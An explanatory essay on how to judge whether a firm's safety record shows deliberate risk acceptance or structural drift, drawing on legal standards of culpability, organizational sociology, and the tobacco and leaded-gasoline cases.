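# Deliberate Risk Acceptance or Structural Drift: Reading Technology Firms' Safety Records

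## Two explanations of a bad safety record

A firm's safety record here means what the firm wrote, measured, decided and said about a hazard, internally and in public, rather than its accident statistics. Most of it stays private until a product or operation hurts someone, when a lawsuit, official inquiry or leak may expose it. Readers tend to explain a bad record in one of two ways. Deliberate risk acceptance means that identifiable decision-makers understood a specific danger to other people and chose to proceed. Structural drift means that incentives, routines and divided information reduced safety margins, although no one chose the resulting danger. Historians, sociologists and juries have argued over which explanation fits cigarette makers, sellers of leaded gasoline, an oil company, NASA and carmakers, and more recently social media and AI companies.

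Suppose a company makes battery packs for homes, and one of them starts a fire. A lawyer finds an internal memo from eight months earlier that reads, "We have seen this fault before; schedule holds." On the first explanation, the writer knew that a connector could overheat, knew what a delay would cost, and put the schedule first. On the second, the writer meant "we have seen this fault before" as reassurance, because engineers had found the fault in four earlier batches and swapped a part each time, and nothing had burned. One would expect to find this memo about as often under either explanation, so by itself it barely shifts the odds between them (its likelihood ratio is close to one). The odds could shift a good deal with details such as who wrote the memo and for whom, what the fault had done before, and whether anyone had estimated the cost of a delay.

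Which explanation is correct affects blame, legal damages and remedies. Most people blame a manager who knowingly put their houses at risk more than one who failed to notice the risk. In many American courts, the first explanation can lead to punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant and warn others, while the second mostly does not. If a manager weighed the risk of fires against the schedule, a bigger penalty or a different manager might change the outcome. If nobody weighed the risk, the next manager inherits the same deadlines and habits, and there is no decision about risk for a penalty to influence.

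### Legal states of mind

Criminal law has the most exact vocabulary here. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt, has four states of mind, running from most to least culpable. As Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, the aim was to get rid of words such as "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. Pennsylvania's legislators enacted a close copy in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". The battery maker could stand on any of the rungs:

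| State of mind | Requirement for a harmful result | The battery maker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | Managers ship the packs because they want fires, say to ruin the retailer whose name is on the box |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" | Managers read a forecast that about ten packs will burn, believe it, and ship |
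| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | Managers read a test report that the connector can overheat, with no estimate of how often, and ship |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and missing it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | Several customers complain of scorched casings, nobody compares the letters, and managers ship in ignorance |

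Mass production makes it easier to meet the standard for knowledge. Suppose the company sells 500,000 packs and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of catching fire. The risk to each customer is small, but the expected number of fires is ten, and the chance of none at all is about 1 in 22,000. A manager who believes those figures is practically certain that at least one customer will have a fire. Legal theorists disagree about whether that should count the same as near-certainty about one particular victim, and the definition does not settle it. If it does count, every large carmaker also meets the standard, because it can be practically certain that people will die in its cars.

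The most important distinction for safety records is between recklessness and negligence, which depends on whether the firm was aware of the risk. Where a criminal statute names no state of mind, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness, so in those cases awareness also separates a crime from a blunder. Deliberate risk acceptance mostly corresponds to knowledge and recklessness, and drift to negligence or no legal fault, but the match is loose. A firm that accepts a known risk for good reason, as anyone who sells a useful but dangerous tool does, is not reckless, because the risk is justifiable. An engineer who has seen a fault so many times that he now rates it harmless is aware of the fault, but it is harder to say whether he is aware of the risk, and a prosecutor and a sociologist might well disagree.

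California's rule on punitive damages has civil juries consider almost directly whether a defendant knew of the danger. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3294*, a plaintiff whose claim does not arise from a contract can recover punitive damages by proving "oppression, fraud, or malice" with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. Malice includes an intent to injure, which would be unusual in a product case, and despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Judges can use the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (2023) to explain to jurors that this disregard means the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. Jurors must also find the conduct so vile or contemptible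 that reasonable people would despise it. They may infer malice from indirect evidence, without an admission by the defendant.

When the defendant is a company, jurors also have to decide whose awareness counts. An officer, a director or a "managing agent" must have committed the conduct, authorized it, or learned of it afterwards and approved it. A managing agent is an employee whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy, and supervising a large staff is not enough to qualify. So the plaintiff cannot get punitive damages on the strength of a callous battery memo if a line supervisor wrote it and nobody above him read it, but she may if the head of product wrote it. The rule protects companies from punishment for the acts of junior staff, which seems fair, but it has the awkward effect of making a company safer from punitive damages when bad news stops at middle management than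 when it reaches senior executives.

### What a company knows

In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, took nearly the opposite approach to scattered information. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports on them until May 1985. The trial judge told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew at work, an approach known as the doctrine of collective knowledge. If employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then the bank knew all of it. The jury acquitted two former head tellers of aiding the offence and convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts. The bank objected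 that the instruction let a jury convict a company merely for poor internal communication, which is negligence. The appeal judges rejected this argument, reasoning that companies divide knowledge up as a matter of course and should not be able to plead innocence on that ground.

The decision is narrower than the A, B and C formula suggests. The offence also required willfulness, which, unlike knowledge, jurors could not piece together from several employees. They had to find either one employee who willfully failed to file or "flagrant organizational indifference", which they were to judge by what the bank did to train staff, check compliance and respond to warnings. There was also plain evidence of individual knowledge, because a former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once declined to file because the man was "a good customer". The case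 is therefore a weaker precedent than it looks for a firm in which nobody knew all the facts. It does support a practical point about evidence, since the First Circuit let jurors treat the bank's slowness after it learned of the investigation as evidence of its earlier state of mind.

Suppose the battery maker's test lab knows that the connector overheats under heavy load, its sales staff know that customers run the packs under heavy load, and its service desk knows that casings scorch. If their knowledge is combined, the company knows it is selling a fire hazard. But under California's rule, if no managing agent knows all three facts, the company may lack the awareness for which a jury could punish it.

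Sometimes the information is missing because someone deliberately avoided getting it. The standard authority on wilful blindness is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer in a foreign market, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying, and he failed to find SEB's. The justices upheld the verdict against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. Under their test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A person who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and the justices held that recklessness did not meet the patent statute's knowledge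 requirement. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model instruction for criminal juries, also excludes a defendant who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

An executive who cancels a load test because they suspect it would fail meets both conditions, but one who never funds it because the quarter's budget has run out does not. In either case the files contain no test result, so an email about why the test did not happen may be more useful than any other document.

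### Calculation and its setting

Sociologists have their own version of the dispute. In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz described the "amoral calculator", a manager who breaks rules or causes harm whenever the expected gain, G, exceeds the expected penalty, p × F, where p is the chance of punishment and F is its size. If keeping the battery on schedule saves $10 million and the chance of punishment is 5%, only a penalty of at least $200 million will stop him. The model implies that the way to deter such managers is to raise p or F. Kagan and Scholz also allowed for offenders who are incompetent or who misunderstand the law.

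The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that researchers had mostly assumed that offenders weigh costs and benefits, and had seldom tested this. She noted that Peter Grabosky found careful weighing in only two of the 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that he examined. This suggests that such calculation may be uncommon, but public bodies have no shareholders to satisfy, and a file can easily lack a calculation that someone made in their head. Gilbert Geis's 1967 study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, however, offers evidence of calculation, quoting executives who knew that the practice was illegal and harmful.

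Vaughan's alternative is situated action. People choose rationally, but only among the options they can see from their position, and the organization's goals, past decisions and division of labour have already narrowed those options. She based this account largely on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Two of her terms are now used well beyond sociology. Normalization of deviance means that a group redefines danger signs as acceptable, step by step. Structural secrecy means that divided work and reporting rules keep people from seeing the whole danger, even though no one is hiding it. If she is right, the threat of punishment often fails because the people it should deter do not think they are doing anything wrong. She still favours punishment for accountability and restitution, but she argues that it does not change the conditions people work in, so the next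 person in the job faces the same pressures, and that a fine can even add to the competitive strain that caused the trouble.

A defender of deterrence could reasonably reply that no engineer needs to have the penalty in mind if the board does, because the board sets the schedule and the safety budget. Vaughan comes close to this view when she suggests that regulators make top administrators bring their goals into line with their resources. She also concedes that settings can produce amoral calculation. Geis's executives are hard to assign to either explanation. On Vaughan's rereading, they were following the norms of their industry and did not see themselves as deviant, even though they knew they were breaking the law. To a court, they acted knowingly and the norms are at best mitigation, but the norms may matter more to someone trying to prevent the next conspiracy.

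### Rasmussen's model of drift

Normalization explains how a group stops noticing danger, but it does not fully explain why the danger would keep growing. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a mechanism. He pictured everyday work as movement within three boundaries. If work crosses the first, the firm fails economically. If it crosses the second, the workload exceeds what the staff will accept. The third is the boundary of safe performance, and people who cross it may lose control of the process and be unable to regain it.

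Workers have some latitude inside the space because no procedure settles every detail. They reorder steps, or do a check at the end of the shift instead of the start. Rasmussen compared these small local variations to the Brownian motion of gas molecules, which has no overall direction. But management presses for lower costs, which pushes work away from economic failure, and people look for easier ways to do a job, which pushes it away from overload. Both pressures favour variations that save money or effort. As these variations become normal practice, the whole pattern of work migrates towards the boundary of safe performance.

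People often don't know when to stop because they cannot tell where the boundary is, and the precautions are part of the reason. A well-designed hazardous system has several layers of defence, so weakening one has no visible effect. The safe limit for one worker then depends on which layers other people, perhaps in other departments, have already weakened. In the battery company, the connector runs hot, but a thermal cut-out keeps it from overheating. Purchasing later switches to a cheaper cut-out, unaware that the connector depends on it.

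Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced contributions from the ship's design, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, the design of the berth, the decision to move the ship to that route and time pressure on the crew. Managers in different parts of the business were each trying to save money locally, and none could see the combined effect. A single act then set off the accident, but he argued that if an extra precaution had prevented that act, an ordinary lapse elsewhere would very likely have set it off later. He was pessimistic about the usual remedies because safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they last, and when designers widen the margin, people adapt and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it.

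Rasmussen's account is persuasive, but it contains no measured quantities. He supported it with disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, and did not compare them with firms that felt the same pressure and had no accident. Still, a reader can look for the pattern he describes, a series of small relaxations over months or years, each with a sensible local reason. Such a pattern does not fit well with a single decision, but drift among the staff does not rule out a choice by senior management. A senior manager may have watched the margins shrink and let them, and somebody set the cost pressure to begin with.

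### How outsiders get the records

An outsider needs the firm's documents to tell which of these happened. In a lawsuit, they come through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Official inquiries can gather far more. The presidential commission on the *Challenger* accident assembled over 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, which then went to the National Archives. Vaughan used them to reconstruct decisions about the shuttle's booster rockets from 1977 onwards. Company papers sometimes reach archives too, usually decades later. Employees also sometimes leak files to a journalist or a regulator.

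How documents become public affects what a reader sees. A plaintiff's lawyer picks out the few pages that will hold a jury's attention, and a leaker takes whatever alarmed him. Neither has much reason to keep the routine reviews and weekly summaries that would show whether "schedule holds" was a shocking thing to write or something the company wrote every month. Drift shows up mainly in those routine files. Interviews after the event are a poor substitute because, as Vaughan points out, many of the pressures on the people at NASA were invisible to them.

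Some documents never come out because of privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers. A client loses this right by using the communications to further a crime or fraud. Privilege covers what client and lawyer tell each other, not the underlying facts, so copying the legal department on a test report does not make the report secret. But executives who weigh a known danger against the cost of being sued are quite likely to do so with a lawyer present. The absence of such a discussion from the disclosed files is therefore only weak evidence that it never took place.

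## Tobacco: private knowledge, public denial and destroyed documents

American cigarette makers' private files on the hazards of smoking are more open to the public than any other industry's files on a hazard. They also led to an unusually firm ruling on intent in 2006, when a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deliberately deceived smokers for about half a century. Selling cigarettes was legal throughout, so her ruling concerns what the companies said about the danger rather than their decision to expose people to it. It is still relevant to deliberate risk acceptance, because the companies must have known of the danger to lie about it knowingly.

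### How the files came out

Merrell Williams, a paralegal, stole the first large batch of internal papers from a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. As Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* recounts, two lawyers passed them to Congress, and a set also reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. According to *The Cigarette Papers*, by Glantz, Bero and colleagues, his set came in May 1994 in a box of 4,000 pages from a sender known only as "Mr. Butts". Documents rarely capture how people talked, but Jeffrey Wigand, who had run Brown & Williamson's research until the company fired him in 1993, said on the television programme *60 Minutes* in February 1996 that staff commonly described the company as being in the nicotine delivery business.

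Williams had selected his papers and Wigand had lost his job, so a sceptic could reasonably ask what the rest of the files contained. Minnesota's 1994 lawsuit against the industry did much to answer that, because the companies handed over enough documents in discovery to fill a depository. In 1998 five manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states and the District of Columbia, which settled claims over the cost of treating smokers. The agreement also closed the industry's joint research and lobbying bodies and put the companies' litigation documents online. UCSF, the university that had received the box, now runs a searchable archive of them, so readers can check a quotation against the whole memo.

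The federal government sued in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which forbids people to run an enterprise through a pattern of crimes such as mail fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, Judge Kessler dismissed two counts that sought past medical costs and ruled that she would decide the rest without a jury. The trial opened in September 2004 and lasted nine months. The evidence included 84 live witnesses, written testimony from 162 and almost 14,000 exhibits, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). Kessler's decision, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), was 1,683 pages long, according to *Making Sense of the DOJ Ruling*. She thought that the government had far exceeded the usual civil standard of proof,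 and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) repeats her phrase "overwhelming evidence".

### The claim that nicotine is not addictive

Kessler found fraud on several subjects, including lung cancer, secondhand smoke, "light" cigarettes and addiction. Addiction is the easiest to trace from laboratory findings to public statements.

Company scientists were treating nicotine as a drug by 1962. That year Sir Charles Ellis, scientific adviser to Brown & Williamson's parent, British American Tobacco (BAT), told a company conference that nicotine was "a very fine drug" and that smoking was a good way to take it, as quoted in PBS's *Act I, Scene 2*. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), a *JAMA* study of the leaked papers, found that staff of the two companies researched and discussed the pharmacology of nicotine from 1962 to 1984. Ellis did not call nicotine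 addictive in that remark, but later statements at Philip Morris came closer. In 1974 one of its scientists told the company's president that habit and social behaviour could not adequately explain smoking. In 1981 an executive wrote in an article that the body "builds up a requirement" for cigarettes. Several industry lawyers were dismayed that he had published this, but none disagreed with it. William Farone, a scientist at the company for 18 years, testified that executives, scientists and marketing staff widely accepted that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking.

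The most famous document is a memo that Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote on July 17, 1963, about the U.S. Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking. Yeaman states in his own voice, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The list of diseases that follows, with lung cancer at the top, is weaker evidence, because he presents it as what he assumes the Surgeon General's committee will say and adds that the company challenges it. Frontline's commentary nevertheless treats the list as an admission. Elsewhere in the memo, Yeaman gives his own view that the odds are heavily against proving smoke harmless.

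The full memo shows what Yeaman, the company's top lawyer, knew about nicotine in 1963, and also that he had considered a more candid course than the thirty years of denial that followed. He wanted the industry to fund massive research into lung cancer, stop repeating "not proven" and print a warning on the packet, though he joked that he might be tarred and feathered for suggesting the warning. He thought the company would have a strong moral obligation to share a better filter with its competitors. But he also wanted the industry free to attack the Surgeon General's report, and he expected a warning to help in court, since smokers who had read one could hardly deny accepting the risk. In any event, he wrote, a successful new brand could pay for "a number of judgments for damages". That remark comes close to the reasoning of the amoral calculator, who weighs sales against penalties.

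"Doubt is our product" is an even better-known line but weaker evidence on this point. It comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal to add defensive editorial text to advertisements, and the quoted passage concerns disease and does not mention addiction. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only an educated guess about who wrote it. The writer also hoped that a public controversy would let the company put across "the real facts about smoking and health", and may have believed that such facts existed. The line would be of little use to a plaintiff who had to show what a managing agent knew.

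A less quotable memo from 1972 is more useful because it is signed and describes an existing policy. Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, wrote to the institute's president that the industry had followed a single strategy for nearly twenty years. The strategy consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to a passage from Kessler's opinion quoted by SourceWatch.

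In public, the industry compared smoking to harmless pleasures. A 1982 Tobacco Institute press release summarized testimony that smokers' "attachment" to cigarettes was like an attachment to tennis, candy or rock music. Another, in 1988, described the feelings of people who quit as ordinary frustration at giving up a habit. In April 1994 the heads of the major companies told a congressional hearing that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* quotes them alongside Yeaman. One of them, Thomas Sandefur, ran Yeaman's old company. Testimony to Congress did not count towards the verdict, however. Kessler excluded six alleged acts of fraud because she held that the constitutional right to petition the government protected them, and she relied on press releases, advertisements and letters.

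The design of cigarettes shows what the companies did with their knowledge. In 1963 a Brown & Williamson researcher told BAT that a programme was under way to breed tobacco with any desired level of nicotine, according to Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II*, which draws on documents from the Minnesota suit. The researcher was interested in what consumers preferred, and a company could control nicotine for taste or consistency without intending to addict anyone. The evidence on light cigarettes is harder to explain that way. A 1978 BAT memo acknowledged that most habitual smokers who switch to a weaker brand compensate by smoking it harder, and so take in more tar than advertised. Farone testified that his supervisors at Philip Morris tried to keep the company from publicly acknowledging this, and Kessler found that the companies went on selling light brands as less harmful. She also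 found that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction. The companies now have to publish that finding, in wording reproduced in Stops With Me's *corrective statements*, but the statement is not a confession because a court ordered it.

### How Kessler inferred intent

Some of the evidence of lying was nearly direct. In 1981 an independent study found a correlation between secondhand smoke and lung cancer, and the Tobacco Institute announced that it contained a statistical error. Kessler found that industry consultants had told the institute and two manufacturers that the study was correct and that the institute knew there was no such error. William Kloepfer, the institute's head of public relations, warned its president that a court might one day find that "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". Such documents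 are rare even in this archive, and Kessler relied mostly on inference.

She based her inference partly on how closely the companies worked together. In December 1953, their presidents met in New York to plan a response to public alarm about cancer, and they jointly hired a public relations firm. According to a planning memo, the companies agreed that none would claim its brand was less likely to cause "you-know-what". On January 4, 1954, they published a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they treated the link to lung cancer as unproven. The industry held that position for more than forty years.

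Drift alone is hard to accept as an explanation for the companies' agreement not to advertise safer cigarettes. In Rasmussen's model, managers respond separately to local pressures, and a company facing competition has good reason to advertise a safer cigarette if customers are frightened. Agreeing not to do so requires people to see the danger to the whole industry and decide on a common response. The agreement did not hold completely, since the companies later marketed light brands to reassure worried smokers. But they kept acting together. The 1998 settlement required them to dissolve their joint centre for research on indoor air, and two days after signing it, Lorillard's general counsel wrote to three competitors about a plan to reinstate the centre.

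Lawyers also controlled part of the science. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), another *JAMA* study of the leaked papers, examined how industry lawyers helped choose outside research projects. A long section of Kessler's opinion covers research that executives and lawyers directed jointly, including "special projects" under the Council for Tobacco Research and several numbered accounts that the lawyers ran. The council was nominally a research body, but some of its special projects were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for litigation. Any defendant may hire experts for a trial, but it was deceptive to present work done for that purpose as part of an open scientific inquiry.

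When lawyers commission research, the company can also claim privilege over the results, and a court may never see unfavourable ones. The crime-fraud exception limits this tactic. The side seeking the papers must give the judge some evidence that the client used its lawyers to further a crime or fraud, and the judge may then read the papers in private. In 1998 the trial judge in Minnesota applied the exception and ordered the companies to release tens of thousands of documents they had withheld. The best proof of the fraud may be in the withheld papers, so a plaintiff's chances are probably much better if a leak or an earlier lawsuit has already provided some evidence.

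Kessler left valid claims of privilege in place, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* required the companies to list withheld documents online with dates, authors, recipients and the basis for each claim. A researcher could see that a lawyer and a scientist had exchanged, say, thirty letters in a month without reading any of them.

### The deleted emails

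In October 1999, soon after the federal case began, Kessler ordered the parties to preserve all potentially relevant documents. Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, kept deleting email more than sixty days old from the whole system every month for at least two years. Employees were supposed to print and keep anything relevant. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of July 2004 describes at least eleven managers and officers who did not, including the senior vice-president of corporate affairs, a senior scientist and the director of corporate responsibility. The companies learned of the problem in February 2002, let the deletions continue that month and in March, and told the court in June.

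Kessler ordered the two companies to pay $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each of the eleven employees, and barred those employees from testifying at the trial. She refused the government's more drastic request to presume that Philip Morris had marketed cigarettes to young people, manipulated nicotine and failed to market potentially less hazardous products. She said that nobody could know what the emails had contained, and that such a presumption "casts too wide a net".

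Kessler's ruling on the deleted e-mails does not establish a cover-up. She described "reckless disregard and gross indifference", and Philip Morris called the loss "inadvertent", according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Fined for Deleting E-Mails*. An automatic purge, with a print-and-keep rule that busy executives ignore, is much what one would expect from drift. The two further months of deletion look worse. By Kessler's estimate the company had been through hundreds of smoking lawsuits, and more likely thousands, so its lawyers almost certainly saw why the continued deletion mattered. Her 2006 finding of deliberate suppression rests on wider evidence that employees and lawyers destroyed documents and concealed research to limit the companies' liability.

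### The defence

The companies had a reasonable argument about the word "addiction". The Surgeon General's 1964 report classed smoking as a habit, and no Surgeon General's report called nicotine addictive until 1988. The companies argued that they had kept to the older, narrower definition, and that Kessler had turned a disagreement over a word into a fraud case. The appeal judges answered that she had found more than the use of an outdated definition. The companies had tried to make quitting sound much easier than they knew it was, and some of their representatives had testified that nicotine caused neither addiction nor "dependence". A sincere preference for the older definition would also not easily explain the comparison of nicotine to tennis.

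In asking the Supreme Court to hear the case, R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued more broadly that the statements were opinions in continuing scientific disputes, or were true on at least one reasonable reading. This argument is most plausible for secondhand smoke, on which Kessler herself found no scientific consensus before 1986. But a company can be certain of something that outsiders still dispute, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit said the question was what the defendants knew. Reynolds also argued that nobody had found that any individual said something they believed was false. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's opinion, which in some instances found direct evidence that company representatives knowingly made false statements.

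The companies also denied that they had formed a single enterprise, and they argued that the government's witnesses were biased because those witnesses had spent their careers in public health. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Kessler's reply that by the same logic she would have to disbelieve most of the companies' own witnesses, who had earned large sums from the industry. On the enterprise question, the appeal judges accepted that the companies competed in some respects but upheld her finding that they had committed the fraud together. Their agreement does not independently confirm every fact, since an appeal court overturns a trial judge's findings only if they are clearly wrong, and the judges remarked that they might not have reached all of the same conclusions. However, the companies did not challenge many of the most damaging findings about their own knowledge.

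### Liggett leaves the group

Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers, broke with the others in March 1996. Its controlling owner, Bennett LeBow, settled a class action by smokers and then, within two days, the claims of five states. A year later, Liggett settled with 22 states. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, restricted its advertising and helped the authorities pursue its competitors.

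Kessler's final order does not apply to Liggett because she held that it had withdrawn from the conspiracy and was unlikely to break the law again, and RICO allows a judge to impose remedies only to prevent future violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* simplified this by reporting that she had found Liggett not liable. The appeal opinion still lists Liggett among the companies that had committed racketeering acts, by mailing letters about the special projects.

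LeBow may not have acted out of conscience. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* found that the settlements earned impressive returns for his shareholders while the rest of the industry lost heavily. But he showed that a cigarette company could tell the truth about addiction and stay in business. In 1997, after Liggett's settlements had become public, the chief executive of Philip Morris still testified that if cigarettes were habit-forming at all, they were much more like Gummi Bears.

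### Whose intent counted

Mail fraud requires a specific intent to deceive, but a company has no mind of its own. In its *Post Trial Brief* (2005), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the collective knowledge and intent of a company's employees could establish unlawful intent, and also that employees of every defendant had individually intended to defraud. Kessler used both ideas in her opinion. On appeal, the companies argued that she had relied on "collective intent", which went beyond the collective knowledge that the First Circuit had accepted in the Bank of New England case.

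The appeal judges said they were "dubious" of collective intent, citing among their reasons the stricter rule for willfulness in the Bank of New England decision. They left the theory undecided because Kessler had also made proper findings about individuals. Joseph Cullman, president of Philip Morris, said on television in 1971 that cigarettes posed no hazard to pregnant women or their infants, although his own head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier. For most executives, there was no such direct evidence, and the judges approved an inference instead. If a company's research shows that smoking is addictive, its staff accept the result in internal memos, and its chief executive then denies it in public, a court may conclude that he meant to deceive, even if nobody can show that he read the memos. He was at least reckless about the truth, which the judges held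 was enough.

In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), Altria Group asked the Supreme Court whether a company could have an intent to defraud without evidence that any particular individual had it. The Court declined to hear the case. Altria had a point, because inferring that an executive knew something, without showing that the executive had seen the evidence, comes fairly close to pooling what everyone knew. The strength of the inference depends on the subject. Kessler thought it "absurd" to suppose that such senior people did not know what their companies had learned about smoking, and she was surely right about cigarette makers, since nicotine was central to the product and the research went on for decades. The inference would be much weaker against the head of the battery company, who might well never hear about a faulty connector.

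The federal case cost the companies little directly. The same appeal court had ruled in 2005 that RICO does not let the government recover past profits. Kessler could therefore order the companies to correct their statements, stop using words such as "light" and disclose documents, but she could not make them hand over what they had earned from the fraud. A manager weighing expected gain against expected penalty would have found little to deter him in this judgment, though more in the settlements with the states.

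### What could still be drift

The record shows that senior people at the main companies and the Tobacco Institute knew that smoking caused disease and addiction, and arranged for the public to hear otherwise. Drift cannot explain this, because drift depends on people losing sight of a danger, and these executives' own researchers kept reporting it. But Kessler found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately rejected feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. Technical difficulty, or the caution of separate departments, could partly explain why they did not sell one.

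Junior employees may also have believed much of what they said. The Tobacco Institute trained company representatives in the industry's message at its "College of Tobacco Knowledge", to which Kessler devotes a section of her opinion. A press officer who joined in 1985 and was taught there that the science was unsettled might have repeated it sincerely. A brand manager for light cigarettes might have trusted the official tar ratings, because the few people who understood how smokers compensated kept it to themselves. To that manager, this would have felt like structural secrecy, although Vaughan's term does not strictly apply when somebody is hiding the information on purpose. Kessler found that the enterprise had continued as a single unit through decades of personnel changes. That finding helped to establish liability, and it also suggests that by the 1980s many employees were defending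 a position that other people had chosen in 1953.

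## Leaded gasoline: research controlled by the seller

Cigarette executives denied what their own scientists repeatedly told them. The companies that put lead into gasoline had less need for denial, because their chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, told them for four decades that the public was safe. He may well have believed it. But the companies also paid for most of the American research that could have proved him wrong, so it is harder to tell than with the cigarette makers whether they accepted the risk deliberately or drifted into it.

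### The first warnings

Engines of the 1910s "knocked" when fuel burned too early in the cylinder, which limited their power and mileage. On December 9, 1921, Thomas Midgley, who worked under Charles Kettering in the research laboratories of General Motors (GM), found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped the knocking. Historians knew little about GM's private discussions of the additive until 1991, when the General Motors Institute released about eighty boxes of early research papers, mostly from Midgley's files. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) uses these papers to reconstruct what the company knew and when.

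Four scientists sent Midgley alarming letters in 1922, including Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and authority on car exhaust, and Charles Kraus, who had worked on the compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'* (1985) reports that in October the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the U.S. Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked the chairman of DuPont, GM's part-owner, whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied on December 30 that they had given it "very serious consideration", though "no actual experimental data has been taken". He nevertheless predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Leaded gasoline went on sale about a month later.

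By then Midgley himself had lead poisoning. In January 1923 he turned down speaking invitations because his lungs were affected and he needed fresh air. While recovering in Miami, he wrote to an oil engineer that exhaust did not contain enough lead to worry about, but that "fanatical health cranks" might bring about legislation. In March he told Kettering that they could count on at least 20% of the gasoline market, at three cents gross per gallon. Americans bought about eight billion gallons a year, so a 20% share would gross about $48 million annually.

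### The danger in the plants

The concentrated additive soon began killing people who made it. A worker at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, died in September 1923, and two GM workers in Dayton, Ohio, died the following April. In June 1924 GM's president, Alfred Sloan, approved a medical committee, which delivered a highly cautionary report on August 20. Irénée du Pont, a GM board member, told Sloan that he was "not disturbed by the severity of the findings". He reasoned that nitroglycerin was more hazardous to make, and that exhaust would produce only a fraction of the lead dust that came from worn paint. That month GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive.

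Standard had meanwhile built its own plant at Bayway, New Jersey, in less than three months. Its process was more dangerous than DuPont's but cheaper, by about a twentieth of a cent per gallon of treated gasoline. DuPont engineers who visited in September saw men open the reaction vessel by hand and scrape steaming lead residue through a grate in the floor. According to a DuPont history, the engineers were "greatly shocked" and their warnings were "waved aside". DuPont's legal department wrote that history in 1936 to prepare for an antitrust case, so it had reason to make Standard look careless. In October 1924 five Bayway workers died after hallucinations and violent delirium, though more workers died at DuPont's plant than at Standard's. Kovarik's figures for the three sites add up to 15 deaths by March 1925, but his later article in *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2005), gives at least 19.

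Sloan wrote on November 11 that the accident had revealed nothing "that we did not know four or five months ago", when executives "sat around the table and analyzed the hazard". He thought that logically they should not change the project at all, but that for psychological reasons it was now much more important to avoid another accident. The letter is an unusually clear record of deliberate risk acceptance, with named people, a specific danger and a decision to go on. But Sloan was writing about a factory accident, and the letter does not establish that he expected exhaust to poison the public.

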